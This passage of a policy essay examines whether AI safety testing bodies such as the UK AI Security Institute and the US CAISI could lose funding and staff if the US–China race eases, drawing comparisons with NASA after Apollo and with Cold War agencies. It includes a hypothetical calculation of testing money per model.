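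The American case suggests that rivalry is not the main source of money for safety bodies. Trump talks about beating China far more than Burnham does, yet CAISI has only about an eighth of AISI's budget. Rivalry may also fund secret tests by American defence and intelligence agencies, which would not appear in CAISI's accounts. But of the two public bodies, AISI seems to have gained money and attention from fear of harm, while rivalry seems to have given CAISI duties without enough money to carry them out well.

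### Where the historical comparison fails

Unlike Apollo, AI testing has no end point. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests that began in November 2023, and companies have kept releasing more capable models since then. Their use of AI in research could make testing still harder. The institute's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that AI agents already write code, repair research systems and run experiments at AI companies, though people still set the priorities. More capable AI can do more of this research, which can produce still more capable AI, and progress could then outpace efforts to measure and test it.

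This makes it less likely that an AI safety body would run out of work as NASA did, but doesn't guarantee that anyone would pay for the work. The Pentagon cut its developmental testers in the 1990s just as its weapons came to rely on more software. AISI's primer also says that AI progress could slow. A slowdown would make testing easier, but ministers might then decide that a smaller institute was enough.

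NASA also had to find a new purpose after the Moon landing, whereas AISI could keep its original one. AISI was founded out of fear of harm, so its main justification would survive an end to US–China rivalry. The American centre, which has duties concerning adversaries, would be harder to justify, although it could return to the safety work for which the Biden administration created it.

In other ways, an AI safety body is more fragile than NASA was. NASA owned its spacecraft, so it could still examine them after losing engineers. AI companies own their models and share them with AISI partly because its testers tell them useful things. If budget cuts drove out the best testers, companies would have less reason to cooperate, and AISI could lose access to their models too. Weaker access would then make the remaining jobs less attractive. An AI body's losses may therefore be more closely connected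 than those of the historical agencies, which could lose money, staff and authority one at a time.

Experts could also leave AISI faster than they left NASA as Apollo wound down. Apollo's contractors were cutting jobs at the same time as NASA, so engineers had fewer places to go. AI companies would still be hiring after a diplomatic deal, so AISI's staff could leave as soon as their work became less interesting or their jobs less secure. After a market crash, however, companies might lay off the kind of people AISI struggles to attract. Even a reduced budget could then buy more expertise, provided that ministers let AISI hire.

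The historical evidence is also thin. The nuclear laboratories, the Pentagon's testers, the arms control agency and the Navy's submarine engineers all faced the end of the Cold War. With Apollo, that makes two episodes, both in the United States and both involving rivalry with the Soviet Union. A pattern across the four agencies may therefore reflect American politics in the 1990s more than any general rule about fading threats.

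These agencies are also well known partly because something notable happened to them. Few historians would study an agency that lost its rival, kept its budget and went on working quietly, so the famous cases could make decline look more common than it is. Hindsight also makes causes seem clearer than they were. Someone who knows that Marshall's rocket teams broke up can easily find the warning signs, but similar signs probably appeared at agencies that recovered. Lewis's count of 426 American agencies avoids the bias toward famous cases, but he did not test what happened when a threat receded.

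### An illustration with less money and more models

Suppose a testing body has £40 million a year and tests 20 models. The figures are an illustration and do not describe any real institute. Its resources per model are

40 / 20 = £2 million

The race then loses its political force. The body loses 30% of its money, which leaves £28 million, while the number of models it should test doubles to 40:

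28 / 40 = £0.7 million

Resources per model have fallen by 65%, more than twice as much as the budget has. The body could still test 14 models as thoroughly as before, but it would have to choose them before knowing which were dangerous. Or it could test all 40 with about a third of the previous money for each, and risk missing problems that take a long time to find.

The result changes a great deal with the number of models. The next table keeps the 30% cut and varies only that number.

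| Models to test each year | Money per model | Change from £2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | £0.70 million | −65% |
| 30 | £0.93 million | −53% |
| 20 | £1.40 million | −30% |
| 14 | £2.00 million | None |

If an easing race led companies to release 30% fewer models, a safety body could lose 30% of its budget and still spend as much on each test. This is the best case for those who think the race holds safety work back. But it requires companies to slow down, and an agreement between two governments may not be enough to slow American companies that are competing with one another.

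Spending per model is also only a rough measure of test quality. Automation could make some tests cheaper, as when AISI used language models to grade its sabotage scenarios. But a model that can complete longer tasks usually needs longer tests. If the length of tasks that models can complete kept growing as fast as AISI found in its cyber tests, £2 million might soon buy less thorough testing than it did a year earlier.
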